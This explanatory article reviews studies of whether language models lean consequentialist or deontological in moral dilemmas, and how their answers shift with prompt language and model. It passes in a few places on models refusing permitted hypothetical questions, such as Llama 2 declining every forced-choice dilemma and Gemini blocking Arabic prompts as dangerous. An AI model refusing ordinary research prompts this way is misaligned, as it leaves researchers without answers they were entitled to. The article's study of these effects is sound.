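# How language models' moral leanings vary with prompt language and between models

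## What does it mean for a language model to lean consequentialist or deontological?

A large language model, such as GPT, Claude, Llama or Qwen, is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to reply to a prompt, the text a user gives it. People ask these models moral questions, including standard dilemmas from philosophy classes. The same model can give a different verdict when the prompt language changes, and two models can disagree about the same dilemma in the same language. Psychologists have reported a similar "foreign-language effect" in people, who make more utilitarian choices in some dilemmas when they read them in a foreign language.

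Much of the research tests whether a model favours the option with the better overall outcome or the option that respects a duty, a right or a prohibition. Favouring the better outcome is a consequentialist lean, which papers often call "utilitarian", and favouring the duty, right or prohibition is a deontological lean. Both terms describe a pattern in the model's output. Like most people, a model can show the pattern without holding any theory of ethics.

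### The trolley and the footbridge

Consequentialists judge a choice by its results. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, measure those results by happiness or welfare. Deontologists hold that some choices are wrong however good their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes this as the Right having priority over the Good. For example, a deontologist can object to breaking a promise simply because it was a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that for a classic utilitarian, breaking a promise is wrong because of its effects on other people.

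The two theories usually condemn the same things, so philosophers invented cases where they disagree. Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway trolley who can steer away from five workmen onto a side track, where one workman will die. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the decision to a passer-by standing at a switch, and thought that the passer-by may throw it. In another of her cases, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Everybody she asked thought this was impermissible.

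In both cases one person dies and five live, so a consequentialist who counts only lives has no reason to treat them differently, and should push. Deontologists do have a reason, but they disagree about what it is. One popular test is to imagine each case without the one person. The five would still survive at the switch, because the trolley would run down an empty track, but they would die in the footbridge case, because the rescue needs the man's body. Whoever pushes him therefore uses him as a means. Thomson thought this test too simple. She described a side track that loops back towards the five, so that only the body of the one workman stops the trolley, and judged that one may still throw the switch. She proposed a distinction based on rights instead. Throwing the switch redirects an existing threat by a means that infringes nobody's rights, whereas shoving a man off a bridge wrongs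 him even if the trolley never touches him.

Both cases are sacrificial dilemmas, in which some people survive only if others come to harm. But only the footbridge case gives much evidence of a model's lean, because a deontologist can also think it permissible to throw the switch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when the choice is simply between saving a few people and saving more, many deontologists would save the larger group, while others would toss a coin. So saving five people instead of one doesn't show that a model is consequentialist.

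### Forced choices and the Moral Machine

The simplest way to read a lean off a model is to give it a dilemma with two options and record which one it picks. Much of the multilingual work of this kind borrows its dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, gathered 40 million decisions there, in ten languages, from people in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw 13 scenarios, and in each the car had to hit one of two groups. The scenarios varied nine things:

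- the number of lives on each side, and whether they were people or pets
- age, gender, fitness and social status
- whether pedestrians were crossing lawfully
- whether the victims were pedestrians or passengers
- whether the car had to swerve or stay on course

The researchers summarised the choices with the average marginal component effect, or AMCE: how much one feature of a scenario changes the chance that respondents spare a group. Take an invented example with pedestrians on one side and passengers on the other. In 100 scenarios the pedestrians are the larger group, and respondents spare them in 80. In another 100 the pedestrians are the smaller group, and respondents spare them in 30. The AMCE of being the larger group is then

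80/100 − 30/100 = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50,

or 50 percentage points. Zero would mean that numbers made no difference, and a negative value that respondents favoured the smaller group. The effect is an "average" because ages, genders and the rest vary from scenario to scenario, and the calculation averages over them.

Some studies instead report the share of scenarios in which the larger group survives. In the example, the larger group survives 80 times in the first hundred and 70 times in the second, so the share is 150 out of 200, or 75%. A preference of 75% and an AMCE of 0.50 can therefore describe the same behaviour, and two papers may seem to disagree when they only use different scales.

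Researchers who give these dilemmas to language models have to push them to choose, because models often avoid a clear answer. For *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) wrote 460 short scenarios in English and used Google Translate to put them into 107 languages. They started each answer with an unfinished sentence about whom the car should save and left the model to complete it. They showed each pair of options in both orders, and they stopped describing the options as swerving or keeping going because the word "swerving" biased the models' choices. In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) told models to type only "1" or "2". The three Llama 2 models they tested never produced a usable session. One reply was that the model could not make decisions resulting in harm or death to any living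 being. That refusal may only reflect safety training, but it is also about as deontological an answer as the dilemma allows, and the method cannot count it.

The preference for saving more lives has a deeper weakness as a measure of lean, because a strong preference fits both consequentialism and deontology. The car will hit somebody whatever happens, and nobody's body is used to stop it. The wording that Jin and colleagues used also removes the difference between acting and standing by. The dilemma is therefore like the switch case of the trolley problem, or something milder. A weak preference for the larger group is still informative, since it is hard to reconcile with consequentialism.

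Several of the other preferences are even weaker evidence of a model's lean. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* scored 51,122 Moral Machine respondents against different ethical theories, but left out social status, gender and fitness because those theories do not distinguish between people on those grounds. A model could therefore move far from human answers about executives and homeless people without changing its lean. The human answers are also an uncertain baseline. Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the trolley-type format itself produced people's apparent wish to spare women over men and the rich over the poor.

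### Ratings, written reasons and questionnaires

Ratings of permissibility come closer to testing the distinction in the footbridge dilemma between harm as a means to some good and harm as a side effect of it. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, generated stories with each kind of harm. In one, an architect can renovate a park, but the neighbourhood loses the use of it for a while. The researchers also varied whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether the architect acted or failed to stop a colleague. They asked 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 how permissible the conduct was. Both the people and the models gave lower ratings when the harm was a means.

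Someone who looked only at outcomes should rate the two versions the same, so the gap between them is a clearer sign of a deontological lean than any count of lives saved. However, the gap was only 0.09 in the human ratings, compared with 0.24 for whether the harm was avoidable, which a consequentialist would care about too. The harms were also mild, such as a closed park, and far less serious than a death in a trolley problem. The researchers chose mild harms because earlier work had found that severe harm can mask the effects of other factors.

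Another approach is to classify the reasons a model gives rather than its verdict. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 self-driving-car scenarios in English and listed 16 kinds of reason found in the replies. Eight count as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or the most years of life, and eight count as deontological, such as treating everyone equally, protecting the vulnerable or choosing at random. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the reasons and matched human annotators fairly well (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect). The final score is the consequentialist share of the reasons minus the deontological share, so it runs from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist). If six reasons in ten are consequentialist, the score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

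The same researchers scored the models' choices separately from their reasons, from 0 for always saving the smaller group to 1 for always saving the larger. The two scores moved in opposite directions when the order of reasoning and deciding changed. When models reasoned first and then decided, their reasons averaged 0.05 and their choices 0.79. When they decided first and explained afterwards, their reasons became more consequentialist, averaging 0.23, but they saved the larger group less often, and the average for choices fell to 0.64.

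Part of the trouble is that the scheme for sorting reasons counts equality as deontological, although utilitarians also insist on impartiality. The belief that every life has equal worth is a good reason to save five people over one, and models that cited equality more often did save the larger group more often. Samway and colleagues concede that some reasons could fit either category. They also warn that the reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its answer, so the classification is good evidence of how a model justifies a choice but weaker evidence of why it made that choice.

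Some studies use questionnaires instead of dilemmas. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2024) asked 15 models to rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with the nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a test that psychologists use on people. Four statements concern instrumental harm, such as whether innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall. Five concern impartial beneficence, such as whether it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could do others a great deal of good. Both attitudes are part of utilitarianism, but a respondent can hold one without the other, as most of the models did. Only instrumental harm is relevant to the footbridge dilemma. A single "utilitarian" score from such a scale may therefore combine two measures that move in opposite directions.

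### Direct and indirect measures

Direct measures of a model's lean include how strongly it prefers to save more lives, which framework its reasons belong to, its footbridge verdicts, the gap between its judgements of harm as a means and harm as a side effect, and its instrumental-harm scores. None is perfect, but each places a model on a scale from consequentialist to deontological. Much of the research on moral judgement across languages uses measures that cannot place a model on that scale.

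Accuracy measures how often a model agrees with human annotators on a set of moral questions, such as ETHICS, a widely used collection of commonsense moral judgements. It does not show whether the model leans consequentialist or deontological. If agreement falls from 80% in English to 65% in another language, the model has departed from the annotators more often, but it could be too permissive about lying for a good cause, too strict about it, or making more random mistakes.

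Harshness, meaning how severely a model condemns conduct, also doesn't show a model's lean on its own. A model that rates every act two points worse in one language than in another is more severe toward both the person who pushes and the person who refuses to push. Only a change in the gap between the two ratings would suggest a change of lean.

Psychologists use moral foundations to sort moral concerns into kinds such as care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Differences in a model's scores on these foundations can show that prompt language changes its moral output, but not that the model has become more consequentialist or deontological. A rise in care scores is easy to misread as a consequentialist shift, because care sounds like concern for outcomes while authority and purity sound like rules. But in the footbridge dilemma, care for the man on the bridge is a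 reason not to push him.

### Three rival explanations

On the training-culture explanation, text in each language reflects the morals of the people who write it, and a model learns those morals along with the grammar. Vida and colleagues accordingly hypothesised that a model's preferences in a language would resemble those of people who speak it. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* reports that Moral Machine participants in a broadly Western cluster of countries were much more likely than others to strongly prefer saving the larger group. If the explanation is right, a model should favour the larger group more in German than in Japanese, however good the translation. Models that learn from different mixtures of text should also differ from each other, even in English.

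The second explanation is that the model isn't responding to the same dilemma in each language, because the translation is wrong or the model handles the language poorly. If so, the differences should be largest in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. They should shrink when a competent speaker corrects the translation or a stronger model is tested, and they should not follow cultural patterns. The share of unusable answers is an unreliable measure of this problem. Vida and colleagues lost 38% of sessions in Arabic and 1% in English, and suspected that the models represent some languages poorly. But they also lost 28% in Russian and only 5% in Japanese, which is hard to attribute to a shortage of Russian text, and many of the Arabic failures came from Gemini blocking prompts as dangerous.

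A model may also have no settled moral tendency in any language, so that its verdicts depend on incidental features of the prompt. If so, rewording a dilemma in English should change about as many verdicts as translating it does, and the changes should run in both directions. Two measures help to test this. The flip rate is the share of dilemmas on which the verdict changes when one condition changes, and the net shift is the change in the overall percentage of one verdict. If translation turns 15 verdicts in 100 towards saving the larger group and 13 away from it, the flip rate is 28% and the net shift is only 2 percentage points. Instability would produce a high flip rate with almost no net shift, whereas a cultural influence should move verdicts mostly in one direction.

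Marraffini and colleagues found that replies differed significantly between phrasings of the same instructions, and they averaged over six phrasings to cancel the effect. They excluded 5 of their 30 measurements because the answers were too erratic to interpret. The other 25 were consistent enough to report, which is some evidence against the strongest version of this explanation, though all of it comes from tests in English.

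## Does the same model make different life-and-death choices in different languages?

Researchers have put the same forced choices to language models in as many as 107 languages, and the answers change with the language. Whether a model also becomes more or less consequentialist is much less clear. The two largest experiments used models from before 2025, and most of the language differences they describe concern things like pets, fitness or obeying the law. They also disagree on a more basic point, since one found that Llama 3 70B usually saves the larger group and the other found that it prefers to save the smaller one.

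### Trolley problems in 107 languages

Jin and colleagues ran the broadest test, which they call MultiTP. They presented each of 460 self-driving-car scenarios in 107 languages and with the options in both orders, for a total of 98,440 prompts. In most scenarios, the two groups at risk differ in only one way: species, age, gender, fitness, social status or number. When the groups differ in number, they usually contain the same kind of character, so the choice might be between two girls and five girls.

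The 19 models included GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and several versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi. Their developers have since replaced them, so the results only show how models behaved up to 2024. Swapping the order of the options made little difference. GPT-3 kept its choice 87% of the time, and every other model did so at least 94% of the time. Newer models refused to answer more often than GPT-3, mostly on sensitive topics such as gender, but gave definite answers about saving more lives.

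For each language, Jin and colleagues calculated six percentages, such as how often the model saved the larger group. They reported the spread across languages as a standard deviation, from 14.7 for Phi-3.5 MoE to 24.7 for Gemma 2 9B. This number is easy to misread because it combines all six preferences. Read literally, the formula measures the typical distance between the six percentages in one language and the model's averages. If so, a single preference typically differs from its average by a modest amount, about 6 percentage points (14.7/√6) for the steadiest model and 10 points (24.7/√6) for the most variable one.

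The paper plots the preference for saving more lives by language group and does not list it for each language. It does give an average for each of the seven Llama models, ranging from saving the larger group 73.7% of the time (Llama 3 8B) to 83.2% (Llama 3 70B), equivalent to AMCEs of about 0.47 and 0.66. So these models favoured the larger group overall, which fits either theory.

In their text, Jin and colleagues describe language differences in other preferences. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the languages into four groups by how similar Llama 3.1 70B's answers were. In one group of 24 languages, including Georgian, Filipino, Tamil, Yoruba and Dutch, the model placed more value on animals than in the other three, where it always favoured humans over pets. In another group, which includes Hungarian, Kazakh, Thai and Zulu, it had almost no preference for fit people over unfit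 ones.

The result about animals may have little to do with morality. Llama 3.1 70B saved the humans 87.1% of the time on average. If it always saved them in the other three groups, and each language counts equally, it saved them only about 43% of the time in these 24 languages. That is close to chance, and a model that couldn't follow the question would give a similar result. Poor comprehension is a plausible explanation for its answers in Hawaiian or Hmong, which are also in this group, but much less plausible for Dutch.

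The language groups also change from model to model. Llama 3.1 70B gave similar answers in English, Chinese and Arabic, while its answers in German fell in a different group with Spanish and Russian. GPT-4 gave similar answers in German and Chinese. Its English answers were grouped with Arabic, Russian and Japanese, and its Spanish answers with Cebuano, Latin and Tajik. The groups would probably be more stable if models simply absorbed one moral outlook from English text and another from German text.

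### How answers can vary without favouring major languages

The MultiTP paper reports "significant variance in alignment across languages" in its abstract and no significant inequality between high-resource and low-resource languages in its conclusion. These findings are compatible because how closely a model's answers match human answers can vary between languages without tracking how much text is available in each language.

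Jin and colleagues measure closeness with a misalignment score. They treat the six preferences as coordinates and calculate the distance between the model's answers and those of people in the Moral Machine. Zero means a perfect match, and the largest possible distance is √6, or about 2.45. These are some of the scores for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Language | Misalignment with human answers |
|---|---|
| Luxembourgish | 0.37 |
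| Chinese | 0.38 |
| Hindi | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.54 |
| Malayalam | 0.54 |
| English | 0.58 |
| Icelandic | 0.58 |
| Catalan | 0.59 |
| Spanish | 0.68 |

The scores vary a good deal between languages, but they show little relation to how many people speak each one. The models do about as well in Luxembourgish as in Chinese, and worse in Spanish than in Icelandic. For each of the 19 models, the correlation between a language's misalignment and its number of speakers was between −0.07 and 0.09, and none was statistically significant.

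The second claim is only about the number of speakers, so a correlation with the amount of training text could still exist. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much training text a language has. Icelandic has few speakers but a lot of text for its size, while some languages of Africa and South Asia have tens of millions of speakers and much less text than one would expect.

Equal misalignment doesn't imply equal answers either. Suppose people save the larger group 80% of the time, and a model saves it 60% of the time in one language and 100% in another. On this preference, the model is 20 percentage points away from people in both languages, but its answers in the two languages are 40 points apart. The misalignment score would not show this difference in consequentialist lean.

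The misalignment score also depends more on other preferences than on the number of lives. When Jin and colleagues compared models, misalignment correlated most strongly with the preferences about gender (0.87), age (0.69) and fitness (0.68). The other three preferences, including the one about the number of lives, had correlations of at most 0.45. A model can therefore look badly misaligned mainly because it saves women too often, whether or not it is consequentialist.

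Some of the differences may also come from wording rather than language, because rephrasing a prompt within one language changes some answers too. In a smaller test of two Llama 3 models, at least four of five paraphrases produced the same answer for only 76% of the samples. Translating a prompt changes its wording as well as its language, although raters who checked the translations in 44 of the languages found most of them adequate.

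### Did Llama 3 prefer to save fewer people?

Vida and colleagues stayed closer to the original Moral Machine. They used the website's code to generate 6,500 scenarios, in 500 sessions of 13, and used its translations to present them in ten languages. Native speakers translated the instruction to type only "1" or "2". The researchers began with 12 models and kept the seven that gave enough usable answers. Three of the seven, Falcon 7B and two sizes of MPT, chose more or less at random in every language. The remaining four were Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, all of which are now old.

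Three of the four models preferred to save fewer lives, and Gemini had no significant preference either way. Llama 3 70B had the strongest preferences. It tended to run over the larger group, to save pets rather than humans, and to save people of low social status rather than high.

Vida and colleagues chart the AMCE for number of lives by cultural cluster rather than by individual language. The Western cluster contains English, French, German, Portuguese and Russian, the Eastern cluster contains Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and the Southern cluster contains only Spanish. Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo both preferred to save fewer people in all three clusters, but less strongly in the Eastern one. This is the preference that matters for consequentialist lean. However, Llama 3 70B's preferences were weaker in general in the Eastern languages, so its answers there may just have been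 closer to random. The average size of its nine AMCEs, ignoring their signs, was 0.20 in the Eastern languages, compared with 0.28 in the Western languages and 0.30 in Spanish.

Missing data cannot explain why both Llama 3 models and GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed to prefer saving fewer people in Arabic, because these models lost no Arabic sessions. Across all models, 38% of Arabic sessions were invalid, against 1% in English, but many of these came from three models that also chose at random elsewhere. Falcon 7B and MPT 7B lost all their Arabic sessions, and MPT 30B lost 63%. Gemini's blocked prompts account for few of the invalid sessions, because it lost only 3% of its Arabic sessions.

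The model may have misunderstood what its answer meant, which is a simpler explanation for this preference than a moral lean. The instruction described the model as a self-driving car that had to choose one of two scenarios, but did not specify whether choosing a scenario meant saving the people in it or killing them. A moral lean would be very strange here, because no consequentialist would kill five people to save one when everything else is equal, and hardly any deontologist would either.

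In the Moral Machine's wording, choosing a scenario means killing the victims in it. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate human behaviour, reproduces an English example in which each option describes a crash and then lists the victims under the word "Dead". Vida and colleagues illustrate their experiment with a case in which option 1 is to run over a dog and option 2 is to run over an old man, two executives, a boy and a cat. Llama 3 answered "2", which is shocking if it meant to kill the larger group but ordinary if it thought it was choosing whom to save.

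The numbers give this explanation some support. Vida and colleagues measured the root mean squared error between each model's AMCEs and the human ones. The three models that chose at random had errors of 0.32 to 0.34. A random chooser has an AMCE of about zero on every feature, so its error is the typical size of the human preferences. A model with exactly the opposite preferences would have twice that error, about 0.64 to 0.67, and Llama 3 70B had an error of 0.672.

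A tendency to answer "1" would not produce this pattern. The researchers randomised which outcome came first, so it would only push the AMCEs towards zero. A bias towards longer options is a more plausible cause, since an option with more victims usually takes more words to describe. But it wouldn't explain why the model also reversed the human preference about social status.

Llama 3 70B's choices are not an exact mirror image of people's. People in the Moral Machine tended to save the young, so a model that gave reversed answers should have seemed to prefer the old. Llama 3 70B showed only a slight preference for the old, and only in Spanish. It may have misread the question in only some scenarios, or it may have no preference about age when it answers in this format.

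The best evidence against a real preference for killing more people comes from MultiTP, in which Jin and colleagues explicitly asked a compressed copy of the same model, Llama 3 70B, whom the car should save. It saved the larger group 83.2% of the time, humans over pets 93.8% of the time, and people of higher status 70.9% of the time. Vida and colleagues found the opposite preference in all three cases. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but it is hard to believe that the model has a stable preference for saving fewer people when it usually saves the larger group if asked directly.

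Results for GPT-3.5 Turbo conflict in a similar way. Kazuhiro Takemoto had earlier given the model Moral Machine scenarios in English and found that it tended to save more people. Vida and colleagues suggest that their own instruction may explain the difference, because Takemoto asked which case was better for autonomous driving, while they deliberately avoided hinting that one choice was better. They did not test this explanation by trying other instructions.

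If the answers are reversed, the language result reverses too. Llama 3 70B would then prefer to save the larger group in every cluster, most strongly in the Western languages and Spanish. That would be closer to the human pattern, in which Western participants are more likely to strongly prefer saving the larger group. The same data could therefore count for or against the idea that models pick up the morals of each language's speakers, depending on how the model mapped "1" and "2" to the choices.

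Wording can have large effects even in a much simpler dilemma. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on four English versions of the switch case. The model answered yes to pulling the lever 14% of the time in the original version, but 99% and 100% of the time in two of the others. It never answered yes in any version of the footbridge dilemma. If the switch versions that got 14% and 99% had been in different languages, the gap would have looked like a large effect of language.

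### A small comparison of Russian and English

In their ITMO University poster *Language-dependent Moral Basis of Large Language Models in a Trolley Dilemma*, Baltsat, Kapitonov and Popov compared how three models responded to Moral Machine scenarios in Russian and English. YaGPT and Gigachat were trained mainly on Russian data, and Phi-3.1 mainly on English data. The researchers made over 80,000 queries to YaGPT and 100,000 to Phi-3.1, but only 3,000 to Gigachat, whose answers were also the least stable.

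The poster's main evidence that prompt language had a marked effect is that YaGPT's answers to Russian prompts had a correlation of 0.67 with human choices, while Phi-3.1's answers to English prompts had a correlation of only 0.18. These two correlations can't establish an effect of language, because the model and the language both changed. YaGPT may be closer to people than Phi-3.1 in any language. Isolating the effect of language would require comparing YaGPT in Russian with YaGPT in English, and doing the same for Phi-3.1.

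The correlations also measure agreement with people across all the features combined, so they do not show whether either model became more consequentialist. The poster reports that, unlike the human participants, the models tended to favour intervening and saving people of higher status. Intervening might be a sign of consequentialism if it saved more lives, but a general preference for swerving is not.

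### Models from 2025 and 2026

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of MultiTP on newer models. The researchers wanted to bring a model's answers closer to those of people in a particular country, but they also measured seven open-weight models without their method for doing this. They used 310 scenarios for each of 20 countries, written in the country's own language. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers calculated its preferences from the probability it gave each letter, with the options in both orders.

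Three of the seven models date from 2025 or later: Magistral Small, Qwen3-VL 8B and Gemma 4 E2B. The table gives the uncorrected distance from human answers for these three and two slightly older models. Distance is defined as in MultiTP, so lower numbers mean closer agreement with people in that country.

| Country and language | Llama 3.3 70B | Phi-4 | Magistral Small | Qwen3-VL 8B | Gemma 4 E2B |
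|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, English | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Germany, German | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Argentina, Spanish | 1.02 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Brazil, Portuguese | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| China, Chinese | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Myanmar, Burmese | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

Some of the differences between rows could come from the people rather than the model, because each country has its own human answers. But countries that share a language have very similar scores. Llama 3.3 70B scores 0.87 for both the United Kingdom and the United States, and between 1.02 and 1.04 for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. Brazil's lower score of 0.52 is therefore more likely to reflect a change in the model's answers between Spanish and Portuguese than a large moral difference between Brazilians and their neighbours.

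The gap between Spanish and Portuguese is smaller in Phi-4, almost absent in Qwen3-VL 8B and Gemma 4 E2B, and slightly reversed in Magistral Small. The table fits Jin and colleagues' finding that major languages have no clear advantage. English surely has the most training text, but all five models are further from people's choices in English than in German, and three do about as well or better in Burmese. The newer models in this study are fairly small, so the largest current models may vary less.

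Dao-Sy and colleagues found that, even after their correction, Llama 3.3 70B saved the larger group less often than people did in every one of the 20 countries. This complicates the idea that Llama 3 only misunderstood which group would die, because these scenarios presented each group as one the car could spare. Llama models may behave oddly whenever the answer is a single letter or digit, or their preference for the larger group may be weaker than it appears when they complete a sentence. The shortfall appeared in every language tested, so it is not itself an example of the prompt language changing the model's preference.

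Other moral judgements still vary with language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found substantial differences between six languages in 13 open-weight models, but it compared the models' judgements with human ones and did not measure the models' moral lean.

The largest effect in a recent model comes from a different kind of life-and-death choice, whether to launch a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave this choice to nine models from six providers. The prompt contained no moral wording and described the same strategic situation in every language. When a strike was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet launched 40% of the time in English and never in Japanese. When the case for a strike was contested, its launch rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1's launch rate also fell, from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese.

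These shifts are far bigger than the typical differences in MultiTP, and they run in one direction. If Claude Sonnet had failed to understand the Japanese, its decisions would probably have become more random, which would not explain a fall from 40% to zero. The result is unlikely to be noise, but it could still depend on the scenario or on how the Japanese prompt phrased the options.

Claude's results in Japanese look more like greater caution in doubtful cases than a general shift between consequentialism and deontology. The fall to zero when a strike was unnecessary could equally be a move towards either theory, since both would refuse to launch it. In the contested cases, either theory could recommend restraint. The most informative case is the one in which a strike is strategically rational, because someone with a firm prohibition on mass killing would still refuse. Touchent found that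 switching to Japanese had minimal effect in that case. The test is imperfect, though, because a strike can be good strategy and still have terrible consequences overall.

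## Do the moral reasons a model gives change with the language?

When a model changes its verdict between languages, it may be applying a different moral principle or drawing a different conclusion from the same principle. The verdict alone cannot show which, so some researchers have studied the reasons models give. In the largest study of this kind, utilitarian reasons were the most common in five of six languages, the exception being Hindi. Neither finding is very secure, because many of the prompts told the model which moral theory to use and the Hindi result comes from a single model.

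### Can a model apply a principle it is given?

Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, tested whether GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B could apply a principle supplied in the prompt to four dilemmas. In one, Monica did most of the work on a scientific paper and must decide whether to make her friend Aisha the first author. The researchers wrote 18 principles, or "policies", for each dilemma, in nine pairs of opposites, based on deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics (which judges a person's character). Some were abstract, such as putting loyalty above impartiality, and others were specific, such as putting loyalty to Aisha above the norms of scientific publishing.

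The researchers translated everything from English into six other languages with Google Translate. They also varied the order of the possible answers, which made 432 prompts per language for each model. They then counted how often the model reached the verdict the policy implied.

| Language | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3% | 58.8% | 78.0% |
| Spanish | 88.4% | 49.8% | 62.5% |
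| Russian | 87.2% | 60.0% | 70.4% |
| Arabic | 79.4% | 59.5% | 47.3% |
| Swahili | 71.5% | 49.8% | 41.2% |
| Chinese | 69.9% | 53.3% | 60.6% |
| Hindi | 62.7% | 51.8% | 50.7% |

These percentages overstate how much the models used the policies, because if opposite policies call for opposite verdicts, a model that ignored the policy and always gave the same verdict would score 50%. Compared with that baseline, ChatGPT made little use of the policies in any language, and GPT-4 made much less use of them in Hindi than in English. The paper describes Llama 2 as the weakest of the three models, but in this table it scores higher than ChatGPT in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. ChatGPT's scores for Spanish and Swahili are also identical at all three levels of abstraction, which may be a copying error.

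The test measures how well a model follows moral instructions, so a high score isn't evidence of the model's own lean. A model with a strong consequentialist lean could still score 100% by following every deontological policy it received. The one hint of a lean is that the models generally did best with consequentialist policies when the policies were abstract. GPT-4 followed these abstract policies better in Arabic, Russian and Spanish than in English. But an instruction to produce the best outcome may simply be easier to apply than one to rank two virtues.

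Agarwal and colleagues also gave the models the dilemmas without a policy, 30 times each per language. GPT-4 was the most consistent overall, giving the same verdict all 30 times in 22 of the 28 combinations of dilemma and language, compared with 15 for ChatGPT and 6 for Llama 2. ChatGPT was more consistent than GPT-4 in English and Hindi, but its verdicts in those two languages conflicted on all four dilemmas. GPT-4's verdicts also changed between languages. In most of the other languages, its usual verdict on whether Rajesh should hide that he eats meat in order to rent a house in a vegetarian neighbourhood was the opposite of its verdict in English.

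The researchers then checked how often each model kept its usual verdict when a policy required the opposite one. ChatGPT did this most often and GPT-4 least. This helps explain the first test's results, because a model can fail to apply a principle either by misunderstanding it or by sticking to its own preference. Llama 2 more often made the opposite error, abandoning its usual verdict when the policy supported it, which looks more like confusion.

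### Ranking the reasons that matter

*Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), by many of the same researchers, applies the Defining Issues Test to the same three models. The psychologist James Rest based the test on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages. People think first about their own interests, then about keeping to society's rules, and at the highest stages about general principles such as justice and individual rights.

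A respondent reads a dilemma, gives a verdict, and then chooses the four most important of 12 considerations. Each consideration belongs to a stage, but the respondent does not know which. The first choice earns 40 points for its stage, the second 30, the third 20 and the fourth 10. Suppose that a respondent's choices belong, in order, to stages 5, 4, 6 and 3. The main result, called the P-score, adds the points for the two highest stages:

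P-score = 40 (stage 5) + 20 (stage 6) = 60.

The other 40 points go to keeping society's rules (30) and to personal interests (10). Khandelwal and colleagues used nine dilemmas and 48 versions of each prompt, with the answers and considerations in different orders. Native speakers checked the machine translations and suggested only small changes of style. The average P-scores were:

| Language | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 70B |
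|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.7 | 48.1 | 48.9 |
| Spanish | 54.1 | 51.2 | 40.7 |
| Russian | 53.3 | 42.3 | 40.6 |
| Chinese | 49.4 | 45.3 | 36.2 |
| Swahili | 47.4 | 39.1 | 30.3 |
| Hindi | 42.4 | 25.6 | not tested |

The paper's introduction says that Llama 2 did no better than chance in Hindi, but the researchers had left Hindi out for that model because the prompts were too long for it. GPT-4 was again the most consistent model. Its best and worst languages were about 13 points apart, compared with about 26 for ChatGPT.

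A lower P-score in Hindi means that the model gave more weight in that language to personal interests, social rules or considerations that belong to no stage. It does not mean that the model is more deontological or more consequentialist in Hindi, because the P-score adds together Kohlberg's fifth stage, which includes both individual rights and the general welfare, and his sixth, which is about universal principles of justice. A utilitarian and a Kantian (a follower of Immanuel Kant, the best-known deontologist) could therefore both score highly.

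Scores on the separate dilemmas are more informative than the averages. They differed most between languages on the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife, a fairly direct conflict between a good outcome and a rule. GPT-4's P-score was 64 in English and 60 in Spanish, but only 38 in Russian, 34 in Chinese and 27 in Hindi. So GPT-4 chose quite different considerations as important, even though it was given the same 12 in every language.

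Similar scores did not guarantee similar verdicts either. GPT-4's average P-scores in English and Russian were only about two points apart, yet its verdicts differed more between these two languages than between any other pair. This is partly because differences on individual dilemmas partly cancel out in the average. GPT-4 scored much lower in Russian than in English on the Heinz dilemma, but about eight or nine points higher on the dilemmas about Monica and Rajesh. P-scores also reflect only the stage of each consideration, and two considerations from the same stage can support opposite verdicts.

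These two studies are now mainly of historical interest. They covered very few dilemmas, and newer models have replaced all three that they tested. The Defining Issues Test also gave the models a fixed list of considerations, so it could not show what reasons they would give on their own.

### Sorting written reasons into ten theories

Farid and colleagues collected written reasons instead for *One Model, Many Morals*. They have revised the paper substantially since the first version in 2025. In the current version, the 13 open-weight models include Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 from 2026, and the six languages are Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Its questions come from four collections:

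- MoralExceptQA has 148 English scenarios about whether it is acceptable to break a rule in unusual circumstances.
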